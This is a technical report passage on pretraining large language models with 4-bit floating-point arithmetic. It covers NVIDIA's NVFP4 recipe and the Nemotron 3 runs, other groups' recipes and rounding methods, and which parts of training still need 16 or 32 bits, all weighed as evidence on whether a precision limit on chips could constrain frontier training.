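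Some of these effects appeared only in the larger model. The random signs and the size of the Hadamard transform made almost no difference to the 1.2-billion-parameter model. At 12 billion parameters, leaving out the random signs reduced quality, and a transform of size 4 gave a higher loss than one of size 16.

Researchers from NVIDIA and two other organisations later compared several recipes in one set of experiments. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Their longest runs used a trillion tokens. The best recipe, which they call Mosaic NVFP4, differs from NVIDIA's in several ways:

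- It rounds weights in strips and then rounds the result again for the backward pass, so that the two versions stay close without square tiles.
- It applies Hadamard transforms in groups of 128 to both backward multiplications.
- It replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with a method that also avoids bias but makes smaller errors.
- It chooses the better of two possible scales for each block of weights and activations.

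With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, Mosaic's final loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss on the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it on the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's earlier recipe. The improvements suggest that the square tiles are one way to fix the mismatch and that FP4 training doesn't require them.

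The BF16 layers have been harder to convert to FP4. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, Mosaic diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Reducing the rounding error did not prevent this, so they suspect that FP4 cannot represent something the BF16 layers need.

They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better than stronger ones at first. A short experiment can therefore show that a method fails badly, but not that it would work in a long training run.

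### The 12-billion-parameter run

In its main experiment, also reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. NVIDIA trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. That version also kept a few layers in BF16, so the experiment measures the effect of moving from mostly 8-bit to mostly 4-bit multiplication.

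For the first 80% of the run, NVIDIA held the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) constant, and the FP4 loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 loss. NVIDIA then reduced the learning rate, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%.

The two models performed similarly on most tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
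| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The coding scores are the main exception. NVIDIA suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score fell at the last checkpoint. That may be right, since other scores differ by several points in both directions. But with only one run in each format, we cannot tell noise from a real weakness in coding.

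NVIDIA also tested whether switching to BF16 late in training could close the loss gap. Switching after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, brought the loss down to the level of the FP8 run. Switching for less than the last 1% left the loss only slightly higher than the FP8 run's.

Most of the benefit came from the forward pass. Switching only the forward pass to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, while switching only the backward pass did not help. The forward pass is a third of the arithmetic, so this required BF16 for only about 6% of the total computation. Under a precision limit, a developer with a small number of unrestricted chips might therefore recover much of the quality lost in FP4.

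### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA then used the recipe for models it released. Its April 2026 report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with the final 15% of the network and the attention projections in BF16. One type of Mamba layer used 8-bit multiplication because, in smaller tests, too many of its values had become zero in FP4.

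During the run, NVIDIA noticed that a growing number of weight gradients were exactly zero, affecting 7% of the parameters by the end. NVIDIA investigated the cause on Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model trained in BF16. A version trained in NVFP4 had about three times as many zero gradients as the original after a trillion tokens. The count returned to normal when NVIDIA switched that version to BF16.

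The BF16 gradients in those places were often extremely small, and FP4 had rounded them to zero. Square weight tiles contributed, since a tile can cover channels with very different magnitudes. The original Nano developed a similar number of zeros, but only after 10 trillion tokens in BF16. FP4 therefore seems to hasten a change that also happens in longer formats. Whether this reduces what a model can eventually learn is unknown.

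NVIDIA also tried switching to 8-bit arithmetic at 19 trillion tokens and continued that branch to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but benchmark scores showed no lasting gain. NVIDIA finished training with the NVFP4 version. The small loss gaps of FP4 may therefore have little effect on the abilities these benchmarks measure.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that NVIDIA pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. To NVIDIA's knowledge, this was the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training at the time. NVIDIA used the same recipe as for Super, with the final 16 of 108 layers in higher precision.

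To compare NVFP4 with BF16 without training a complete BF16 version, NVIDIA took checkpoints from the NVFP4 run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the loss of these branches, a smaller gap than NVIDIA had found in smaller models.

These branches are a limited test because each started from weights already trained in FP4 for trillions of tokens and ran for less than 0.4% of the full training length. The gap was also still growing slightly in the branches from 5 trillion tokens (0.27% to 0.33%) and 10 trillion tokens (0.28% to 0.34%). A model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have done better.

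The run diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, happened because NVIDIA had switched the step that adds up gradients for the output layer from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. Two auxiliary parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, contribute very small gradients to this sum, and BF16 has too few digits to preserve them when they are added to larger ones. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, restored FP32 and continued. Training failed with 16-bit precision in this sum, even though it worked with 4-bit inputs in most of the run's multiplications.

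NVIDIA could not explain the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so FP4 rounding errors at that point were not the immediate cause, though they could still have damaged the model earlier in the run. NVIDIA noticed growing imbalances in the early layers from about 7.5 trillion tokens, which it had not seen in its smaller models. It resumed from a checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens, began reducing the learning rate immediately and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

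Despite these problems, the base model outscored four other open base models on many tests, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. It scored 79.07 on MMLU-Pro, while the best of the others, Kimi-K2, scored 69.15. The comparison shows that a model pretrained mostly in FP4 can compete with other large open models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of FP4, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, NVIDIA had added synthetic questions based on the training sets of public benchmarks.

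No other developer appears to have reported pretraining a large model in FP4. Developers of the leading closed models could be using the format without saying so.

### FP4 weights and FP4 training

Many models are available with FP4 weights, but their developers did not necessarily train them in FP4. A developer can train a model in BF16 and then round its weights to FP4 to serve it faster. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists base models in BF16 alongside NVFP4 versions that the company made after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

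NVIDIA did the reverse with *Nemotron 3 Super*, pretraining it in NVFP4 but releasing the base model in BF16. This was possible because the master weights stay in high precision throughout training. An inspector who looked only at the format of a model's weights could not tell what precision its developer had trained it in.

### Other formats and hardware

Other researchers have tried to simplify FP4 training or bring it to other chips. Several proposals address the difference in rounding between the forward and backward passes. Rahimifar and colleagues, for example, use square tiles of 32 by 32 for both weights and gradients. They trained two dense models (which use all their parameters for every token), with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on up to 100 billion tokens. Average perplexity was 1.3%, 0.6% and 0.5% higher, respectively, than in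 BF16. Training in FP4 without block scaling diverged at about 20 billion tokens.

They expected attention to be especially sensitive, so they also tested a version with 8-bit multiplication for the query and key projections. This version had slightly worse perplexity on all three models, which weakens the case for the 8-bit multiplication. Their chips had no FP4 hardware, so they simulated FP4 rounding in software, which tests a method's accuracy but not its speed.

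A wider range for the block scales could keep blocks from vanishing. E4M3 uses one of its 8 bits for a sign, which a scale doesn't need because it is never negative. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) proposes a format, UE5M3, that turns this bit into a fifth exponent bit. The change raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440 and makes the smallest 256 times smaller. The block in the earlier example, with a largest value of 0.00003, would keep a usable scale.

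The extra range also lets the software measure a tensor's largest value every 50 steps instead of every time it rounds the tensor. Hu and colleagues left out Hadamard transforms and used FP4 in all 112 internal linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. After 188.7 billion tokens, the model had a lower loss than a version trained with NVIDIA's recipe. When they dropped the transforms and the BF16 layers from NVIDIA's format, training ran 21.2% faster.

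Hu and colleagues' result is the most direct challenge to the finding that some layers need BF16. But their run was too short to settle the question, because a model with the same architecture in Agrusa and colleagues' experiment diverged only after 300 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and simulated UE5M3 in software.

NVIDIA also leaves attention in longer formats. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) moves some of attention's multiplications to NVFP4 and keeps in BF16 those most sensitive to rounding. It also reports a run with every transformer block in FP4. But its tests of individual design choices used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 20 billion tokens, far too few to reveal a failure late in training.

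Chip makers other than NVIDIA are also interested in FP4 training. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) studies a 4-bit format for Huawei's AI chips that scales values in groups of 64. The researchers tested it on dense models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They, too, simulated the 4-bit multiplications, so the results are evidence that Huawei's software can imitate FP4 training but don't show that its chips can already benefit from it.

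*Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) studies the same problem on AMD chips, which multiply MXFP4 in hardware. According to Hu and colleagues, it identifies rounding Wgrad's inputs as a major source of failure. NVIDIA applies its Hadamard transforms to the same multiplication.

NVIDIA's Hopper chips cannot run this kind of training directly. NVIDIA's developer guide, *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge*, warns that the recipe fails on Hopper or anything older. A developer could still use FP4 to store data on those chips or send it between them, then convert it to FP8 or BF16 before each multiplication. This could help with mixture-of-experts models, which must store many experts that are idle at any moment. In the HiFloat4 study's 30-billion-parameter model, about 84% of the parameters are in inactive experts at a given step. This approach would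 save memory and communication, but the arithmetic would still use 8 bits or more.

Even on chips with FP4 hardware, the speed gain from training in FP4 is much smaller than the rated figures. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip, can multiply FP4 matrices at up to six times its BF16 rate. On one GB300, NVIDIA measured a 1.68-fold speedup in training an 8-billion-parameter model with its last four layers in BF16. The test ran for 50 training steps on random data, so it measured only speed.

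*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the work around the multiplications, such as finding scales, rounding numbers and arranging them in memory. With NVIDIA's standard software, a model of the same size trained at 27,600 tokens per second on each chip in NVFP4, compared with 18,800 in BF16. Hu's own programs, which combine many of these steps, reached up to 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed.

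Hu also measured how much high-precision layers slow training in his longer runs, of up to 160 billion tokens. Training with NVIDIA's standard FP4 software ended with a loss 1.34% above that of BF16. Keeping the last four blocks in BF16 reduced the gap to 0.87% and lowered speed by only about 2%. Hu's fast MXFP4 version ended 2.11% above BF16. He used a standard transformer of the Llama 3 family, so small loss gaps in FP4 training are not limited to NVIDIA's hybrid models.

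### How close FP4 runs are to frontier scale

We can compare the size of these runs by estimating their total computation. The forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and training takes three times as many. Total computation is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
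|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Agrusa and colleagues' dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Hu and colleagues' UE5M3 model | 8 billion | 189 billion | 9.1 × 10^21 |
| Rahimifar and colleagues' larger dense model | 7 billion | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 |

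Nemotron 3 Ultra used 6.6 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 but fewer than the 10^25 that Inflection AI reported for its FP8 run in 2023. In 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* put the requirement for a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaflops (one yottaflop is 10^24 operations). A run of 100 yottaflops would be about 15 times larger than Ultra's, and one of 500 would be about 75 times larger. Frontier runs have probably grown since that estimate.

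The largest public FP4 run also grew about ninefold between September 2025 and June 2026. The loss gap has not widened with model size. Rahimifar and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models, and NVIDIA measured a smaller gap for Ultra than it had for smaller models, although the comparison for Ultra was less demanding.

The main reason for doubt is that problems with FP4 tend to appear late in training or only in large models, and Ultra had an instability that NVIDIA never explained. A developer attempting a run 15 times larger might encounter new failures and have to restart or redesign the model. That would make frontier training more expensive, but no published result suggests that 4-bit multiplication stops working at a particular size. The BF16 layers are a more definite obstacle, since nobody has shown that a large model can be trained on trillions of tokens without them. On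 a chip whose matrix units handled only FP4, a developer would have to compute those layers by a slower method.

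## Rounding gradients without bias

NVIDIA's FP4 recipe rounds weights and activations to the nearest value but rounds gradients up or down at random. If random rounding needed special hardware, or if its errors grew too large in long runs, gradients would be the weak point of FP4 training that a precision limit could exploit.

### Why gradients are the hardest to shorten

Gradients vary so widely in size that FP4 rounds many of them to zero, even with block scaling.

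Rounding to FP4 also causes large errors in weights and activations, but training can partly correct for these. The software computes the loss from the rounded network, so the optimizer can find weights that work well after rounding. Training has no similar way to correct for errors from rounding the gradients.

Rounding errors that vary in sign from step to step mostly cancel, but errors that tend to have the same sign, called a bias, add up. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists several ways ordinary rounding can produce a bias: small values become zero, very large values are capped at the format's maximum, and the digits of other values may cause them to round in one direction more often.

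*FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman et al., 2025) shows how biased rounding affects a single weight w with the loss ½λ(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value and λ measures how steeply the loss curves. The true gradient is λ(w − w\*). If rounding adds an average error μ, the weight stops moving when λ(w − w\*) + μ = 0, at a distance of μ/λ from the best value. The remaining loss is μ²/(2λ). With λ = 2 and μ = 0.1, the weight ends up 0.05 away, with a loss of 0.0025. More steps or a lower learning rate would not reduce this loss, because it depends only on μ and λ. In a real network the bias changes during training, so this model illustrates the problem but cannot predict its size.

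### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding removes the bias by choosing between the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. Suppose a scaled gradient is 1.2. Its neighbours in FP4 are 1.0 and 1.5, and rounding to the nearest value always gives 1.0. Stochastic rounding gives 1.5 with probability (1.2 − 1.0) / (1.5 − 1.0) = 0.4 and 1.0 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2.

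The same holds for any x between neighbours a and b. The probability of rounding up is p = (x − a) / (b − a), so the average result is a + p(b − a) = x. This doesn't work for values above 6, which have no upper neighbour in FP4, so the software has to choose block scales that leave a small margin below 6.

The drawback of stochastic rounding is a larger typical error. The variance of the result is (x − a)(b − x), which is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the example, whereas rounding to the nearest value gives a squared error of 0.04. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) calculates the mean squared error of NVFP4 on normally distributed numbers as 0.0235 with stochastic rounding and 0.0090 with rounding to nearest, a ratio of about 2.6.

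Larger batches reduce this noise because Wgrad adds up contributions from every token. Suppose 1,000 tokens each contribute 1.2 to the gradient of one weight, for a true total of 1,200. Rounding to nearest gives 1,000, an error of 17%. Stochastic rounding gives about 1,200, with a typical error of √(1,000 × 0.06) ≈ 7.7, or 0.65%. With 4,000 tokens, the typical error falls to 0.32%, while the error from rounding to nearest stays at 17%.

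The extra tokens require more computation. Every batch already contains some noise because it is only a sample of the training text. If rounding increases the variance of that noise by 10%, a batch 10% larger restores the original variance. The sum also has to keep enough digits for the averaging to work, and NVIDIA's recipe adds up weight gradients in FP32.

Random rounding helps only for some inputs. Chmiel and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model and applied random rounding to each of the six inputs to Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad in turn. It lowered the loss when applied to gradients in Dgrad and Wgrad or to activations in Wgrad, and raised the loss when applied to any of the other three inputs. NVIDIA found a benefit only for gradients. Both groups agree that the forward pass should round to the nearest value, because random rounding there only adds error.

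### What the added noise costs

A small increase in loss can accompany a larger drop in how efficiently a model learns facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on invented biographies, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times, and measured how many appearances a model needed to learn a fact. In their main experiment, a model with about 29 million parameters needed 1.32 times as many appearances in NVFP4 as in BF16, although its loss was only 0.5% higher. With the biographies mixed into ordinary web text, the factor was 1.52 and the loss was 2% higher.

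Part of the difference arose because they also tested the NVFP4 models in 4 bits. When they tested the models in BF16, the factors fell to 1.26 and 1.30. Rare facts contribute little to the loss. In the invented data, half of the tokens that state a fact belong to facts seen 256 times, which both models had learned.

Lu and Zhang then rounded only the backward pass. The loss rose by just 0.1%, but the model needed 1.13 times as many appearances. Adding random noise of the same size to BF16 gradients raised the number of appearances needed by a factor of 1.11, so noise can slow learning even when it is unbiased.

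Part of the reason is that Adam, the optimizer they used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Rounding noise increases this estimate, which shrinks the useful part of each step by a factor of √(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the noise's variance to the original gradient's. The noise in the update also moves the weights in random directions. In a test with twice the error of NVFP4, the effect of the smaller steps faded during training, but the random movement remained and accounted for about two thirds of the degradation. A higher learning rate did not help.

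Lu and Zhang's largest model had about 97 million parameters, and they simulated FP4 in software, so the factors may not apply to frontier models. NVIDIA's full recipe, adapted to the small models, reduced the factor on the invented data to 1.17. The recipe helped much less on web text, where the estimate is uncertain.

Their results still suggest that the loss gaps reported for FP4 runs understate how much FP4 training harms a model. A developer could respond by repeating data that contains many rare facts more often, though nobody has tested how that would affect the model's other abilities.

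### From partial to full 4-bit training

Random rounding is older than FP4 hardware. Lu and Zhang trace its use in neural-network training to a 2015 paper by Gupta and colleagues. In 2023, Xi and colleagues trained transformers with 4-bit integers, using Hadamard transforms to control outliers. In another paper that year, some of the researchers behind *FP4 All the Way* rounded gradients without bias to logarithmically spaced 4-bit values.

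Early work on training language models in FP4 used 4-bit numbers for only part of the computation. In 2025, Tseng and colleagues ran the backward pass in MXFP4 with stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms, but kept the forward pass in BF16. Wang and colleagues used 4-bit weights and activations but 16-bit gradients. In *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2025) point out that neither paper simulated complete FP4 training. They tested thousands of combinations of techniques and found that the best trade-offs between accuracy and extra computation came from using stochastic rounding with Hadamard transforms and a scale for the whole tensor.

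Chmiel and colleagues, at Intel and the Technion in Israel, used FP4 for the weights, activations and gradients in all three matrix multiplications. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using 256 of Intel's Gaudi2 chips for about six days.

They had first compared formats on the 350-million-parameter model. Blocks smaller than 16 values brought little further improvement. The format of the block scales mattered more. E4M3, which NVFP4 uses, was among the best, while a scale with one exponent bit and six mantissa bits made training diverge.

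The 7-billion-parameter model finished slightly behind a BF16 version. Its accuracy averaged 57.4% on six tests, compared with 57.9%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.50, compared with 6.29. The researchers then trained it on another 20 billion tokens with the forward pass in FP4 and the backward pass in BF16. Accuracy rose to 58.8% and perplexity fell to 6.24. The BF16 model, also trained on 20 billion more tokens, reached 58.0% and 6.21.

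The run shows that 4-bit gradients can work in a model of this size, but it was too short to rule out a late failure like the one Agrusa and colleagues observed. The Gaudi2 has no FP4 hardware, so FP4 had to be simulated, which made the run slower than ordinary training.

### The gradient-to-noise threshold

Chmiel and colleagues also calculated when rounding noise becomes too large for the gradient. Let g be the true gradient, d the number of parameters, σ the standard deviation of the rounding noise in each coordinate, and η the step size. A matrix H describes how the loss curves, and tr H is the sum of its diagonal entries. The expected change in loss after one step is approximately

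−η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)

The first term is the improvement from moving downhill, and the second is the damage from curvature and noise. With the best possible step size, the loss falls by

‖g‖⁴ / [2(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)]

The researchers looked for the noise level at which this progress is most sensitive to further noise. If the curvature along the gradient is about average, the answer is

‖g‖ / √d = √3 × σ

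The left side is the typical size of the gradient in one coordinate. Chmiel and colleagues conclude that quantized training becomes ineffective once this size falls below about 1.7 times the noise.

Their formula implies a gradual decline, though. Under the same assumptions, a step at the threshold still achieves three quarters of the progress possible without noise. This falls to half when the gradient and the noise are equal, and to a fifth when the gradient is half as large as the noise. These figures assume that the developer reduces the step size as the noise grows. If the developer instead keeps the step size that is best without noise, progress is two thirds at the threshold and zero when the gradient and the noise are equal. In the researchers' simulation of a simple quadratic loss, training slowed near the threshold and stopped at twice the critical noise.

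The ratio worsens late in training because the average gradient shrinks much more than the gradients of individual tokens, which increasingly cancel when summed. Rounding happens before the sum, so its error depends on the size of the individual gradients.

Chmiel and colleagues tested the threshold on a Llama model with 60 million parameters. After 1,000 steps, they switched to more precise gradients, which raised the ratio above √3. The gap to full precision closed immediately.

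By contrast, in NVIDIA's much longer 12-billion-parameter run, switching to BF16 late in training helped only in the forward pass. Chmiel and colleagues also restarted the learning rate when they changed precision in the 7-billion-parameter model, which may explain part of their improvement.

The timing of the gap also suggests another cause. Agrusa and colleagues, like NVIDIA, found that the gap widened while the learning rate was falling. In the formula above, the damage from noise shrinks with the square of the step size, so a falling learning rate should make gradient noise less harmful. Errors in the forward pass are a more likely cause of most of the late gap in those runs.

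If noisy gradients do become a problem near the end of training, fixing them takes little high-precision arithmetic. Chmiel and colleagues used BF16 for two thirds of the arithmetic in the last 20 billion of their run's 220 billion tokens, which is about 6% of the run's total arithmetic. A developer with only FP4 chips could instead enlarge the batch or reduce the learning rate, and accept slower progress.

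### Quartet II

Panferov and colleagues, at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat AI, developed MS-EDEN, a method that avoids bias, as stochastic rounding does, but makes smaller errors. Quartet II, their full training recipe, uses it for the backward pass.

1. The software applies a random Hadamard transform to groups of 128 numbers.
2. It rounds each transformed number to the nearest FP4 value, with one scale for every 16 numbers.
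3. For each block of 16, it calculates how much rounding has shrunk or stretched the block, and corrects the block's scale by that factor.
4. It rounds the corrected scale stochastically to E4M3.

For a shortened example, take a block with the transformed values 6, 3.4, 1.2 and 0.2, which round to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The correction factor is the sum of the squared original values divided by the sum of the products of each original and its rounded value:

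(36 + 11.56 + 1.44 + 0.04) / (36 + 10.2 + 1.2 + 0) = 1.035

If the block's scale was 1.0, it should now be 1.035. The next E4M3 value above 1.0 is 1.125. The software chooses 1.125 about 28% of the time and 1.0 otherwise, so the average scale is correct.

The correction removes the error along the direction of the original block. The direction of the remaining error depends on the random transform, so this error averages out over many transforms. Stochastic rounding randomly rounds each 4-bit number, whereas MS-EDEN randomly rounds one scale for every 16 numbers, and that scale has finer steps. On normally distributed data, MS-EDEN's mean squared error is 0.0094, close to the 0.0090 of rounding to nearest and 60% below that of stochastic rounding.

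The mathematical guarantee is exact only for very large groups, so the researchers also checked for bias in practice. They repeated the backward pass of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on the same batch and averaged the gradients. The squared error of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions, as expected without bias. NVIDIA's stochastic rounding also passed this test, but it failed when combined with a method that picks whichever of two scales gives the smaller error for each block, because that choice reintroduces bias.

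Quartet II reduced the loss gap with BF16 by at least 20% compared with earlier recipes on models of 30 to 200 million parameters. On a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on 38 billion tokens, the gap was 1.44%, compared with 1.92% for NVIDIA's recipe and 1.72% for the best alternative. Most differences on benchmarks were too small to be significant.

The method also adds work to each step. On servers with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters trained 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16.

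Agrusa and colleagues tested MS-EDEN at larger scale as part of their Mosaic recipe. Their 30-billion-parameter model improved most when they introduced MS-EDEN for gradients together with better scales for the other inputs to the backward pass. Also using MS-EDEN for those other inputs brought no clear benefit, which supports NVIDIA's finding that bias matters mainly in gradients.

### Gradients sent between chips

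Developers also compress gradients to send them between chips, which is separate from rounding them for a multiplication. When many chips train one model, each computes gradients from its own share of the batch, and the system combines the results. Researchers have proposed unbiased rounding for this exchange since at least 2017, and MS-EDEN adapts EDEN, a 2022 method from that field. Large runs can still need long formats for this step. In 2026, for example, NVIDIA had to restore FP32 for one such sum in Nemotron 3 Ultra. When compression works, it reduces the traffic between chips, which helps a developer whose chips have slow links. The receiving chip can convert the numbers back to a longer format before adding them, so compression does not help a chip whose arithmetic precision is too low.

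### Stochastic rounding in software

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have an instruction that rounds to FP4 stochastically, but a chip without one can do the same in software. To round 1.2 to a multiple of 0.5, the software adds a random number between 0 and 0.5 and then rounds down. The result is 1.5 whenever the random number is at least 0.3, which happens 40% of the time. Ordinary integer operations can generate the random number, add it and discard the low-order bits.

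The time rounding takes depends on how fast the chip's general-purpose units are. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each rounded gradient takes part in 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions in Dgrad. If rounding takes ten extra operations on units 100 times slower than the matrix units, it takes as long as 1,000 matrix operations, or about an eighth of the time for Dgrad. This is a rough estimate, and there seems to be no published measurement for FP4 gradients. The estimated slowdown is smaller than in early 8-bit training, where running such techniques in software cancelled the gain in speed.

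MS-EDEN needs far fewer random choices. Panferov and colleagues round the block scales with their own bit-manipulation code. On a consumer GPU, the step that corrects the scales took about 1% of the backward pass time for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. All the rounding and scaling of gradients took about 10%, but most of it doesn't involve random numbers.

A precision limit that removed just the stochastic-rounding instruction would therefore slow training only slightly. In every run described here, the matrix units produced gradients in 16 or 32 bits, and software then shortened them. A chip that never produced those longer results would be a more serious obstacle, because software can't round without bias unless it has the digits it is about to discard.

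## The parts of training that still use 16 or 32 bits

FP8 and FP4 training uses 8-bit or 4-bit numbers for the inputs to most matrix multiplications in linear layers. The rest of a training step still runs in 16 or 32 bits. A precision limit could target those remaining operations if developers could neither run them in fewer bits nor move them to other hardware.

### What stays in longer formats

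*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists the parts that NVIDIA's recipe leaves in BF16 or FP32:

- the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers
- the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score
- normalization and other element-by-element steps
- attention, which includes two matrix multiplications that involve no weights. One compares a token with earlier tokens, a function called softmax turns the results into proportions, and the other uses these to average information from the earlier tokens.

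The recipe keeps the master weights, the summed weight gradients and the optimizer states in FP32. In Adam, the most common optimizer, the optimizer states are running averages of each weight's gradient (the first moment, or momentum) and of the gradient's square (the second moment).

We can estimate each part's share of the operations for a standard dense transformer with 32 blocks, 4,096 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which has about 7.5 billion parameters. We assume it trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens in batches of 4 million tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about 12.9 billion operations in the blocks' linear layers, 1.0 billion in the output layer and 1.1 billion in the attention products. The backward pass takes about twice as many for each part, so the shares stay the same.

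| Part | Share of arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers in the blocks (FP8 or FP4 inputs) | 86% | about 4 GB for an FP4 copy of the weights |
| Attention products | 7% | no weights |
| Output layer | 7% | 7% of the weights |
| Embedding | almost none | 7% of the weights |
| Normalization and softmax | about 0.1% | almost no weights |
| Master weights | none (storage only) | 30 GB |
| Summed weight gradients | less than 0.01% | 30 GB |
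| Optimizer states and weight update | less than 0.0001% | 60 GB |

The update takes so little arithmetic because it happens once per batch. Adam needs roughly 15 operations per weight, while the matrix multiplications need about six per weight for each of the 4 million tokens.

The shares of the attention products and the output layer depend on the model's width and the sequence length. In a model four times as wide, each share falls to about 2%. In the original model with sequences of 32,768 tokens, the share of the attention products rises to almost 40%.

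The FP32 items take up 120 GB of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, compared with about 4 GB for the FP4 weights. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) also counts 16 bytes per parameter for ordinary mixed-precision training, with 16-bit weights and gradients.

Training also needs memory for the activations stored for the backward pass. *COAT* (Xi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured the memory used to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters in BF16. Spreading the model over eight GPUs instead of four halved the optimizer states on each GPU, from 13.1 to 6.5 GB, but each still held 25.8 GB of activations. Normalization and activation functions accounted for about half of the activation memory and linear layers for only a quarter, so using FP8 only in the linear layers saves little of this memory.

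### Why small updates need master weights

Suppose a weight is 1.5 and each training step should raise it by 0.0001. BF16 values near 1.5 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding erases every update. FP32 values there are only about 0.00000012 apart, so the FP32 master weight becomes 1.5001, then 1.5002, and so on.

The FP4 copy used for matrix multiplication doesn't change at first, because in a block with a scale of 0.5, FP4 can represent 1.5 and 2.0 but nothing in between. The software makes a new FP4 copy after every update, and for nearly 2,500 steps it rounds the master weight to 1.5. When the master weight reaches 1.75, the copy jumps to 2.0. If the gradient changes direction before then, the master weight moves back and the copy stays at 1.5. The master weight therefore stores the net effect of thousands of updates, each far too small to change the FP4 copy by itself.

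Stochastic rounding can preserve these updates on average without a master weight. For an FP4 weight of 1.5, an update of 0.0001 would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of moving it to 2.0. After 2,500 steps, such weights would average about 1.75, the correct value, but about 61% would still be at 1.5 and most of the others would be at 2.0. In BF16, where the jumps are only 0.0078, a typical weight would be within about 0.04 of the correct value.

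Lost updates are very common in 8-bit weights. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training a trained model with 410 million parameters and rounded its weight matrices to E4M3 after every update. Each of the first 64 updates left about 99.7% of the weights unchanged.

This did no visible harm in the short run. After 256 updates, the validation loss was about 2.421 with rounding to nearest, 2.427 with FP32 weights and 2.447 with stochastic rounding. The order was the same after 512 updates, although the gap between FP32 and rounding to nearest had narrowed slightly. The few updates large enough to survive rounding may be enough to adjust a trained model for a while. When Shang trained models of the GPT-2 family from scratch for 10,000 updates, rounding to nearest did worse than FP32, and stochastic rounding closed about 90% of the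 gap. Pretraining a large model takes far more updates, so the longer test is more relevant.

### Moving updates to other hardware

On current NVIDIA chips, the optimizer runs on the general-purpose cores. Hao and colleagues list FP32, FP16 and BF16 among the formats these cores support on the H100 and B100. The general-purpose cores do not support FP8 or FP4, which only the tensor cores can multiply. Limiting the tensor cores to low-precision formats would therefore not change the weight update.

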